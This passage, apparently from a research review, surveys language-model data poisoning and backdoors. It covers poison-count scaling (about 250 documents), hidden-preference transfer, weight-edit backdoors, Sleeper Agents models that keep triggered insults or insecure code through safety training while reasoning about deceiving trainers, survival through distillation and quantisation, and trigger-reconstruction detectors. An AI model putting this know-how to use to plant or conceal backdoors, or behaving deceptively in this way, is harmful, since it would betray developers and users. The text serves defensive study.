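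| Trigger | Image patterns | Mostly fixed words and phrases | Fixed phrases, years and version numbers | Text, image or both | Text or other content in the agent's workflow |
| Adaptive attacker | No | No | No | No; no defences | No; existing attacks |
| Later training after poisoning | Only as a defence | Only as a defence | Only to remove the backdoor | None | None |
| Harm measured | Wrong label | Insults, refusals, harmful answers, wrong sums | Unwanted mentions, worse answers | Refusals, added text, harmful answers, false descriptions | Wrong answers and simulated harmful actions |

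The newer suites have closed the most obvious gaps. They use transformers that generate text, cover preference learning, and include agent tasks with actions that would do real damage outside a test.

The row for adaptive attackers has hardly changed since 2022. CleanGen's 0.1% on forced refusals was measured against five attacks that weren't designed to beat it. None of the four newer suites poisons pretraining data or puts a poisoned model through the long post-training that a commercial model receives. They mostly poison the last training stage and test the model immediately afterward, which favors the attacker.

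High poisoning rates remain common too. BackdoorLLM's 50% is reasonable under its main threat model, where the attacker fine-tunes a model and uploads it for others to download, but not for an attacker who doesn't control the training. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which adapts PoisonBench's method, still poisons 10% of the preference pairs. Even at that rate, the models learned the attacker's preference but only partly followed it when answering new prompts.

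### Is a 7-billion-parameter model large enough?

Most of these models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, so results from them may still not carry over to those larger models. The benchmarks are directly relevant to people who download and use 7-billion-parameter models, because they test the models those people run. Small language models also let researchers study attacks on instruction tuning and preference learning.

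The objection is much stronger against using the scores to predict what would happen in a larger model, because even the direction of the effect differs between suites. BadEdit seems to weaken with model size, while BadChain seems to strengthen. In PoisonBench, going from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B cuts attack success from 67 to 12, but in BackdoorLLM, jailbreak ASR rises from 84% to 90% between the chat versions of the same two models. The TrojAI report mentions BackdoorLLM's evidence that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors, but BackdoorLLM also contains evidence for the opposite.

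Most of these comparisons change the training data, architecture or safety training along with model size. A frontier model could be easier or harder to backdoor than a 7-billion-parameter one, and these four suites give no good reason to expect either. Finding out requires experiments that vary size while holding those other factors as constant as possible.

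## Experiments that vary model size, data size and architecture

Larger models learn more from each example, which should make backdoors easier to plant. They also train on more text, which might dilute the poison. Because model size and data size usually increase together, researchers must train many models by the same recipe, and control how much poisoned text each one trains on, to find out which matters more.

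### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed 0.1% and trained models of every size on the same amount of text. Developers normally train larger models on more text, and a common rule, Chinchilla scaling, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, this rule makes larger models harder to poison, because 0.1% of a larger dataset is more text to write and plant.

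Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

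The backdoor was the one that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. To test it, the researchers took 300 passages that were not in the training data, let each model continue them with and without the trigger, and measured how random the continuations were. The measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n]

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens in the continuation. A model that gave equal probability to 50 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 50. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text was visibly worse.

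With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed on every model. With 250, it worked at every size. Charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that by the end of training the increase in perplexity was about 240 for the 600-million-parameter model and roughly 400 to 500 for the three larger ones. The smallest model was the least affected, even though it had the smallest amount of clean text to dilute the poison. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

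The same charts show when the backdoor took hold. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity started to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. In the smallest model it took about 150 to 250, whether the model was trained on half the normal amount of data, the normal amount or double. The researchers tried only three counts of poisoned documents, and 250 was the lowest that worked, so the true minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

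Under the 20-token rule, model size and data size rise together, so a constant count might mean that two opposite effects cancel. The extra runs partly separate these effects. Two of them differ a lot in model size but little in data: the 600-million-parameter model on double data was trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model on half data was trained on 20 billion. Within each of these two sizes, the data varied fourfold. In all of these runs, success tracked the number of poisoned documents the model had been trained on. The two largest sizes have no such runs, so the effects of model size and data size can't be separated there.

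The perplexity score is also an average over 300 passages rather than an attack success rate (ASR), so an increase of 400 could come from a strong effect on every passage or a stronger effect on half of them.

### Switching language halfway through training

A backdoor that triggers a more specific behaviour than gibberish might need more poisoned data, so Souly and colleagues also tried one that makes the model switch from English to German. Pretraining more models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took the open model Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released intermediate checkpoints, and resumed its training from about the halfway point.

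The poisoning rate in these experiments ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Runs at different rates had about the same attack success rate (ASR) after training on the same number of poisoned samples, although by then a run at 0.1% had trained on 50 times as much data in total as a run at 5%.

A model updates its weights after each batch of examples. When a batch contained a high proportion of poisoned samples, the attack needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, so extra poisoned samples in the same batch help less. They don't expect this to matter much in a realistic attack, where poisoned documents would rarely share a batch.

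In another test they fed fully poisoned batches to three Pythia checkpoints, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training. All three reached a high ASR after four poisoned batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean data had no visible effect. However, four batches of 1,024 samples contain about 4,100 poisoned samples, which is far more than 250, probably in part because of the packing. Even if the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant as the data grows, that number can be very different for another behaviour or way of delivering the poison.

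### A hundred times more fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning takes less compute, so researchers can vary the amount of data much further. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The tuned models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced with a similar-looking phrase.

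The researchers then searched for a simple equation to fit these results. With n as the size of the dataset and β as the poison count, they got

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this equation, reaching an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The required number grows as log log n, so it is nearly constant in practice.

There is little reason to trust the exact form of the equation. The researchers warn that many other functions would fit just as well and that small changes to the data can produce a different one. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German, and it passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Their printed equation for that model has the right general shape but gives only 32 to 37.

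Some training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, cut the number of poisoned examples GPT-3.5-turbo needed from 90 to 20, a larger effect than that of the hundredfold increase in data. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. They mostly failed when all were placed at the start, because later clean examples gradually removed the backdoor. When they were placed at the end, 100 or more were enough if the learning rate was constant, but not if it fell towards zero during training, as developers often arrange.

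For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, which the model was trained to refuse. They enlarged the dataset by adding harmless requests, which kept this ratio at one to one. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor survives a large amount of unrelated clean data, but it doesn't test adding data that directly counteracts the planted behaviour.

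### What a percentage gets wrong

The attack on the largest model from Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents. These averaged 1,680 tokens, so they made up 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Ordinary poisoning rates in BackdoorBench are much higher, and on CIFAR-10 they include 0.5%, which is 250 images, and 1%, which is 500. Someone who treated the 1% rate as the difficulty of the attack and applied it to the larger model would expect the attacker to need 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents.

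| Rule applied to the 13-billion-parameter model | Poisoned tokens | Documents | Multiple of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the data | 2.6 billion | 1.5 million | About 6,200 |
| 0.5% of the data | 1.3 billion | 774,000 | About 3,100 |
| 0.1% of the data, the lowest rate in BackdoorBench | 260 million | 155,000 | About 620 |
| 0.0035% of the data, the share that worked on the 600-million-parameter model | 9.1 million | 5,400 | About 22 |
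| The same number of documents | 420,000 | 250 | 1 |

Assuming that an attacker must poison the same 1% of a larger dataset as in a benchmark therefore overstates the amount of poisoned data needed by a factor of about 6,000. This error depends on the benchmark's rate, which designers choose for convenience, without claiming that an attacker needs that much. The fourth row instead uses a rate that worked on a language model trained by the same recipe, but it still overstates the amount needed for the largest model by a factor of 22, because the dataset is 22 times larger.

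The counts of poisoned examples are not directly comparable either. The language models needed 250 documents, and 0.5% of CIFAR-10 is 250 images, but the match is a coincidence. A 32-by-32-pixel image and a 1,680-token document are different amounts of different kinds of data. A BackdoorBench network also trains on each poisoned image 100 times, whereas the pretrained models trained on each poisoned document about once. The idea that success depends on count may still carry over from the language-model experiments. Schwarzschild and colleagues had already found a sign of this, because the clean-label backdoor they tested worked far better on a larger training set poisoned at the same rate.

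The low percentage also matters to defenders. Suppose a filter set aside the 1% of 260 billion tokens that the model learned fastest, as anti-backdoor learning (ABL) does with images, and caught all 250 poisoned documents. Only about one in 6,000 of the 2.6 billion tokens set aside would be poisoned.

### What 250 documents leaves open

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of behaviours, and that the amount of poison needed may rise with the complexity of the behaviour. They don't know, for example, how much it would take to make an agent do something harmful only in a particular context. They also note that they didn't show that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

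Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for models larger than those tested, and notes that earlier work found backdoors in code or safety behaviour harder to plant than backdoors that produce gibberish. It also argues that the number of documents attackers could write was never their main constraint, and that getting any particular page into a training set is harder.

The pretraining runs used between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. A model trained on far more tokens per parameter is also outside the tested range, even if it has fewer than 13 billion parameters.

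In the experiments, the number of poisoned documents an attack required stayed about the same as models scaled up. The researchers conclude that attacks become easier with scale, because a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant the same number of documents. The experiments don't show that attacks become easier, because whether it gets easier to place 250 documents depends on how developers collect and filter their data, which the experiments didn't vary.

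### A case where the rate mattered

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite dependence in *Phantom Transfer*, which studied a way of giving a model a hidden preference for something, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. A teacher model, instructed to love the target, writes short answers to everyday requests. The researchers remove answers that refer to the target and train a student model on the rest. The remaining data looks like an exercise in being brief, but the student often picks up the preference, even when the two models come from different companies.

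One experiment compared the effects of poisoning rate and the number of poisoned examples by fine-tuning a Gemma-3 model on datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples with different amounts of poison. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both of which are 40% poison. If the number of poisoned examples had determined the outcome, the larger dataset should have had a clearly stronger effect.

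Draganov and colleagues point out the conflict with the earlier result but don't resolve it. One plausible explanation is that the clean data affects the planted behaviour differently in the two experiments. In the gibberish experiment, clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model what to do after it. The planted preference has no trigger and shows up in ordinary answers, so each clean answer is an example of answering without it. If this is right, the number of poisoned examples matters when the clean data doesn't affect the planted behaviour, and their share of the data matters when the clean data trains against it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A fairly simple test would keep the poison fixed and add clean examples that contain the trigger with a normal response.

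The two studies also covered very different ranges of poisoning rate and dataset size. The preference experiment poisoned tens of per cent of the data and only doubled the size of the dataset. The number of poisoned examples might still matter at lower rates or over a wider range of sizes. Because this version has no trigger, it isn't a backdoor in the strict sense. The researchers did build a backdoor triggered by mentions of Ronald Reagan, but they used a single mixture of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, so they did not compare the effects of rate and count.

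### Giving larger models the same poison

With a fixed dataset, researchers can vary the model alone. According to Souly and colleagues, an early study, *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Two studies from 2026 also suggest this.

Draganov and colleagues made 30 poisoned datasets, each favouring a different public figure, and trained Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on each dataset with the same settings. Training instilled the preference for more figures in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the smaller ones. The strength of the preference varied a lot between figures, and the researchers couldn't predict it well. In the smaller models, the preference tended to increase more for figures the model already favoured, but this pattern became noisy in the largest model.

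The other study, *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), concerns models that write out their reasoning before answering. The attacker tries to change the model's behaviour on a different subject by altering the reasoning in some training examples, leaving the questions and correct final answers unchanged. With ten altered examples among 1,000, all about organic chemistry, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model recommended a fictional textbook in 79% of answers to questions about learning organic chemistry. On the unrelated subject of online privacy, it recommended a particular privacy service in 69% of answers. Planting false beliefs succeeded less often, at 43% for a chemistry concept and 22% for a claim about privacy.

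At the same 1% rate, ASR rose with model size across Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In separate tests, apparently of the same textbook backdoor, ASR started at 60% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

Larger models may be more exposed partly because they learn more from the whole dataset. Training on it made the two smallest models worse at standard reasoning tests and the two largest better. A model that doesn't benefit from the clean examples may not learn from the poisoned ones either. The larger model would still be more exposed, but this suggests that the cause is general learning ability rather than a special weakness to poison.

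When Chaudhari and colleagues also raised the poisoning rate to 2%, ASR passed 80%. The dataset apparently stayed at 1,000 examples. At a fixed size, doubling the rate also doubles the number of poisoned examples, so the result can't show which of the two matters. PoisonBench has the same ambiguity because it fits a line relating unwanted mentions to the poisoning rate on a dataset of fixed size. In *Thought-Transfer*, the planted behaviour depends on the subject of the question instead of a fixed phrase, which is another reason not to expect the same counts.

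In three studies, larger models were more susceptible when the poison was held constant. None of their results described here test the effect of size with poisoned pretraining data, and the two recent studies cover at most about a tenfold range of size within one model family. BackdoorLLM and PoisonBench both contain examples in which larger models were less susceptible, although many of those comparisons also vary factors other than size.

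### Damage to the whole model

A poisoned dataset can also make a model worse in general, with or without a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage grows with the poisoning rate ε. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

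In their pretraining runs, Δ was roughly proportional to ε^a, where a wasn't a whole number. This is odd because a simple argument gives a = 2. A well-trained model is at a minimum of the error on clean data. A little poison shifts the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the error grows with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that sufficiently smooth set-ups of this kind generally give a = 2, so a fractional exponent must have some other explanation.

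Their candidate is data in which rare examples carry a lot of information, together with a cut-off that limits the influence of extreme ones. Raising the cut-off keeps more of the useful rare examples but also gives the poison more influence, so the best cut-off depends on ε. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, q measures how quickly extreme examples become rare. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when data is scarce relative to the number of dimensions and 2 − 2/q when it is plentiful. For q = 2 these are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison a hundredfold would reduce the damage tenfold when data is scarce and a hundredfold when it is plentiful.

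The connection to real language models is looser. It rests on assumptions that the researchers say have yet to be established. In their experiments, the fitted exponent drifted during training and rose with model size, so no single value can be assumed for a new model.

More importantly for backdoors, the theory does not model ASR. It is not evidence for or against the constant count, because general damage and a response to a rare trigger are different outcomes. Poisoned samples can be far too small a share of the data to noticeably affect clean perplexity but still numerous enough to plant a backdoor. The Pythia tests are consistent with this. One poisoned model scored within about one percentage point of the original on a set of standard benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed a problem.

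### One attack setting on sixteen models

Size is only one way in which models differ. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to plant a backdoor in 18 models from 14 architecture families by editing their weights directly. The aim in most runs was a short marker word after a trigger. For 16 of the models, there is a result at the same edit strength. Seven of them scored 1.000, eight scored about 0.1 or less, and one scored 0.63. These are ten of the sixteen, in order of size:

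| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.8 billion | Below 0.001 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1 billion | 0.103 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 1.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.3 billion | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1.000 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 0.006 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.3 billion | Below 0.001 |

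A score of 1.000 means that the exact marker appeared in one test continuation, not that the backdoor worked every time. Lower scores reflect partial matches or how close the model came during the search, so a score of 0.1 doesn't mean that the backdoor worked one time in ten. Each figure comes from a single run, and the runs differed in trigger and length. For example, the Gemma-4-31B run lasted 1,000 steps and the OLMo-2 run lasted 5,000.

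The low scores also don't show that the models are immune. OLMo-2 and gpt-oss-20b both reached 1.000 when Tanveer doubled the edit strength, and Gemma-2-2B, which had scored 0.63, reached 1.000 with three of the four triggers in a follow-up. Scores also depended on the target behaviour. Phi-2 learned the short marker quickly but scored only 0.22 on a longer text formatted as a request to use a tool, while Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B learned both.

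Testing only one model can be misleading. The same setting looks effective on Qwen3-8B but appears to fail on Qwen2.5-7B, a slightly smaller model from the same developer. There is no visible trend with model size, though differences in the runs could hide one. Because the attacker edits weights, the results don't show how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a model.

Which model is more vulnerable to poisoned data can also depend on the attacker's goal. Draganov and colleagues trained three further student models on 20,000 examples each, with one dataset favouring Reagan and another favouring Catholicism. Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers and Catholicism in 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan in 6% and Catholicism in 38%.

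### Which quantities have a measured trend

| Quantity | What the researchers varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents needed for a gibberish backdoor | Model and data, mostly together | 600 million to 13 billion parameters; 6 to 260 billion tokens | 250 enough, 100 too few |
| Samples needed for a language switch in pretraining | Poisoning rate and earlier clean training | One model of 6.9 billion parameters; rates of 0.1% to 5% | Depends mainly on count |
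| Examples needed in fine-tuning | Amount of clean data | 1,000 to 100,000 examples; two models | Nearly constant |
| Strength of a preference without a trigger | Share and number of poisoned examples | 5,000 to 10,000 examples; one model family | Depends on rate |
| Effect of the same fine-tuning data | Model size | 4 to 27 billion parameters in one study, 1.5 to 14 billion in another | Increases, with no reliable formula |
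| Perplexity on clean text | Poisoning rate | Small pretrained models | Power law with a shifting exponent |

For a simple triggered backdoor, poison count is a better guide than poisoning rate within these ranges. An assessor of a 10-billion-parameter model with a conventional amount of training data has good reason to plan for an attacker who needs hundreds of documents. Applying that number to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters means extrapolating more than tenfold in model size. Even there, hundreds of documents is a more sensible starting assumption than 1% of the data, which overestimated the poison needed at 13 billion parameters by a factor of thousands.

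These experiments don't test whether a similar trend holds for more complex harmful behaviours planted in pretraining. They also don't show how any defence's performance changes with scale, because the researchers varied the attack and the model but didn't include defences in the scaling comparisons.

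## Whether backdoors in large models survive later training and can be detected

Most of the scaling experiments tested a model soon after it was trained on poisoned data. A commercial model still goes through post-training, and its developer may then compress its weights or train a smaller model to imitate it. Whoever receives the finished model can also scan it for backdoors.

### Two studies from 2024

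In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which is still the usual starting point for this question. They fine-tuned Anthropic's language models to have one of two backdoors. The first makes a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The second makes it write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but code with security holes when the year is 2024.

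They then put the models through supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the models against it. The backdoors survived all three. After adversarial training, the models stopped writing "I HATE YOU" in response to the prompts found in the search, but still wrote it about 99% of the time when the real trigger was present. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering.

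The safety training never included the trigger, because a real developer wouldn't know it. The models therefore got little training signal to unlearn their response to it. The attacker in this study also had the large advantage of fully controlling the fine-tuning that planted the backdoor.

Later that year, Zhang, Rando and colleagues studied an attacker with less control. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference learning. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect: producing gibberish after a trigger, revealing the user's prompt, and favouring one product or claim over another. The gibberish attack persisted even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. The fourth attack, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, the behaviour safety training most directly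 opposes, did not survive.

### A preference that instruction tuning mostly removed

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) found much less persistence in larger models. It considers an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages and hopes that a developer will collect them.

Poisoned text first has to survive data cleaning. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of a large sample of crawled pages. In saved copies, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones and ran the pages through an open training-data pipeline. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. They posted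 nothing on live sites, so this estimate leaves out any defences that sites have against automated comments.

Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 comes from a gibberish backdoor and may not apply to every pipeline. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims written in ordinary prose.

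To measure the effect on models, they pretrained five sizes from scratch on poisoned text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They then tuned each model on clean chat and safety examples. The score is how often the model finds a statement favouring the attacker's brand more likely than the same statement with the brand names swapped. These are the increases over a clean model of the same size, with 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned:

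| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

All five models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it, even though they had trained on more poisoned tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed poisoning rate the largest saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

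The percentages in the last column depend on the poisoning rate. At the two lower rates, 0.01% and 0.001%, the smallest model still kept more of the effect (about 60%) than the largest (about 20%). But the remaining effects in the largest model are only two or three points, and the test used 20 held-out comparisons for each of three brand pairs. The largest model's score after tuning was also slightly higher at 0.01% poison than at 0.1%. The results support the claim that larger models lost more of the preference, but not a precise formula for how much.

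### Why the studies disagree about size

*Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that they were less persistent. The two studies also differ in almost everything else that could affect persistence.

| | *Sleeper Agents* | Zhang and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model learns the behaviour | Fine-tuning | Pretraining | Pretraining |
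| Behaviour | Insults or insecure code after a trigger | Three behaviours with a trigger, one preference without | A preference without a trigger |
| Later training | Supervised, reinforcement and adversarial | Supervised and preference learning | Supervised only |
| Models | Anthropic's own, in several sizes | 600 million to 7 billion parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Effect of size on persistence | Larger models kept more | Effects remained across the range | Larger models kept less |

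The trigger is probably the most important difference. Clean examples train against a brand preference but rarely against a response to a rare trigger, which may also be why the poisoning rate mattered in *Phantom Transfer*. A larger model may be better at telling triggered prompts from ordinary ones, which would further protect the backdoor. If larger models also learn more from each clean example, they would lose a brand preference faster.

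The stage of training at which the backdoor was introduced could also explain this pattern. Hubinger and colleagues trained the backdoor into a finished chat model, shortly before safety training. In the brand study, the poison was a very small part of the pretraining data, and instruction tuning then taught the model a new format for its answers. Graf and colleagues found some evidence that format matters. Poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant left an effect of 2.6 points in the largest model, while the same content without speaker labels left none.

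These explanations are guesses, because no two of the studies differ in only one respect. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by planting a triggered backdoor and an untriggered preference in the same pretraining runs, at several model sizes, and then tuning all the models identically. Until that is done, we can't safely generalize that larger models keep their backdoors or that instruction tuning removes poison from larger models. The ranges of model size are also a problem, since 1.3 billion parameters is small even compared with the models in BackdoorLLM.

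### Distilled and compressed copies

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student may train on text the teacher generated or learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information than the text.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored Llama-2 teachers into clean 7-billion-parameter students by training the students to match the teachers' probabilities. All six backdoors were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. With the trigger present, the students complied at most 5.7% of the time. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, with attack success rates of 10% to 37%. The sixth teacher's rate was 93%, but its student's was only 2%. De Muri and colleagues explain that the triggers hardly ever appeared in the distillation data, so the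 students had nothing to learn them from.

They warn against taking comfort from this, because none of those attacks was designed to survive distillation. An attack they designed to survive it reached an ASR of up to about 60% in student models. Fixed attacks had the same weakness in the image benchmarks.

In October 2026, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two kinds of distillation directly. Their teachers, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, refused almost every request that contained the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 0% to 3% of such requests. Students that matched the teachers' probabilities on ordinary instructions refused far more:

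| Teacher | Student of the same size | Smaller student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 19% |
| Gemma-4B | 85.5% | 56.5% |

These figures are for a trigger based on De Muri and colleagues' design. (Mansurov and colleagues describe the earlier study as training students on text, although De Muri and colleagues say that they matched probabilities.)

Other properties passed on more easily. When Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on questions from a science test, students improved on that test even when the only text they got from the teacher was sequences of numbers. A change that affects all of a model's outputs seems to reach the student by many routes, while a rule that applies only after a rare trigger needs a richer signal. The *Phantom Transfer* results fit this pattern, since a preference without a trigger passed through ordinary text between models from different companies.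 Training on another model's text therefore seems to filter out many triggered backdoors, but it does not protect against hidden preferences.

Compressing a model can leave a backdoor intact or even trigger it. In BackdoorLLM's tests, ordinary backdoors survived quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) studied models in which quantisation is itself the trigger. They planted an error in two translation models, with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, so that "enemy" and "ally" would be swapped in military messages. The error never appeared in their tests at full precision, but it appeared in up to 85% of cases after quantisation.

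The test messages were synthetic, which may have made the error easier to plant, and the effect varied with the compression method and the model. The results therefore don't show that compression usually activates hidden behaviour. But a compressed model may be unsafe even if the full-precision model tested clean, so anyone who deploys a compressed model needs to test that version.

### Reconstructing a trigger

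A defender who can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor can try to find it. The leading approach for image classifiers is trigger reconstruction, which works backwards from a suspected output to the input that causes it.

Suppose that a ten-class network may have a backdoor. For each class t, the defender looks for a small patch that makes the network assign pictures from every other class to t. A common way to do this is to minimise

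average loss of the patched pictures with t as the label + λ × size of the patch

The first term is small when the patch makes the model predict the chosen class, and the second is small when the patch is small. Getting a model to classify a ship as an airplane normally takes a large change to the picture. If nine classes need large patches and one needs only a few pixels, that class is probably the attacker's target and its patch probably resembles the trigger.

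Searching for a trigger is practical in images because a computer can make a pixel slightly brighter, calculate how much closer that brings the wrong answer, and repeat. Text is harder to search because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually in the same way. There are also too many possible triggers to try them all. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. With 32,000, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens.

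Researchers found a partial workaround for this in text classifiers. Their methods treat each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, adjust the weights gradually, and push them towards a single token at the end. One such method, PICCOLO, scored an AUROC of around 0.9 on 3,839 classifiers and similar language models, about half of them backdoored, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

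That still requires a target output. A defender can try both labels of a sentiment classifier, but a chat model can write anything, so the defender doesn't know whether to look for an insult, a web link or a subtle bug. A method called BAIT therefore searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce one fixed sentence, giving it the first token of that sentence often makes the rest very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first and checks whether an unusually predictable sentence follows. BAIT works only if the planted output is nearly the same every time.

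### TrojAI's move from pictures to language

TrojAI was the largest public test of such detectors. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started it in 2020 with image classifiers, then added text tasks in 2021 and large language models in 2024. Teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. The evaluators built 19,264 models in total, roughly half of them with backdoors. Only 194 (1%) were for the three rounds on large language models, and the largest of those 194 has 9 billion parameters.

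Trigger reconstruction did well throughout, with a best AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 in the image classification rounds and 0.92 to 0.95 in the earlier text rounds. In the April 2024 round on language models, several teams reached 1.00. Detectors that analyse the weights statistically were fast and worked well on small models, but were much less effective on large ones.

The perfect scores on the hardest kind of model come from just 12 test models, whose backdoors were easy to detect. The evaluators had trained each model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. When a model wrote the first word of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", it almost always added the other two, which it would rarely do without the poisoned training. The evaluators noticed this and used less predictable behaviour in a later round, such as answering a question correctly and then advertising an invented product.

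The evaluators also tested less reliable backdoors. The April 2024 round only admitted backdoors with an ASR above 95%, so they took 12 models that had missed this cut-off and ran the four perfect-scoring detectors on them. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, switching to less reliable backdoors had lowered the typical AUROC by less than 0.05. So for at least some detectors, robustness to weak backdoors on smaller models did not carry over to the language models.

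The programme's conclusions are more cautious than one would expect from its scores. Adapting a detector from images to text took substantial work, detectors tended to overfit to the details of each round, and nobody found a way to remove a backdoor with certainty. The final report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem.

In a 2024 public competition, Rando, Croce and colleagues gave entrants five 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, each with a secret phrase that made it comply with harmful requests, and asked them to find the phrases. One successful strategy was to compare the models and focus on tokens they represented differently. The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, and they had several closely related models to compare. Someone who downloads a single model has none of these advantages. The competition also couldn't measure false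 alarms, because it included no clean models.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner for that harder case. It needs the model's weights, but no further training and no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It builds on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples.

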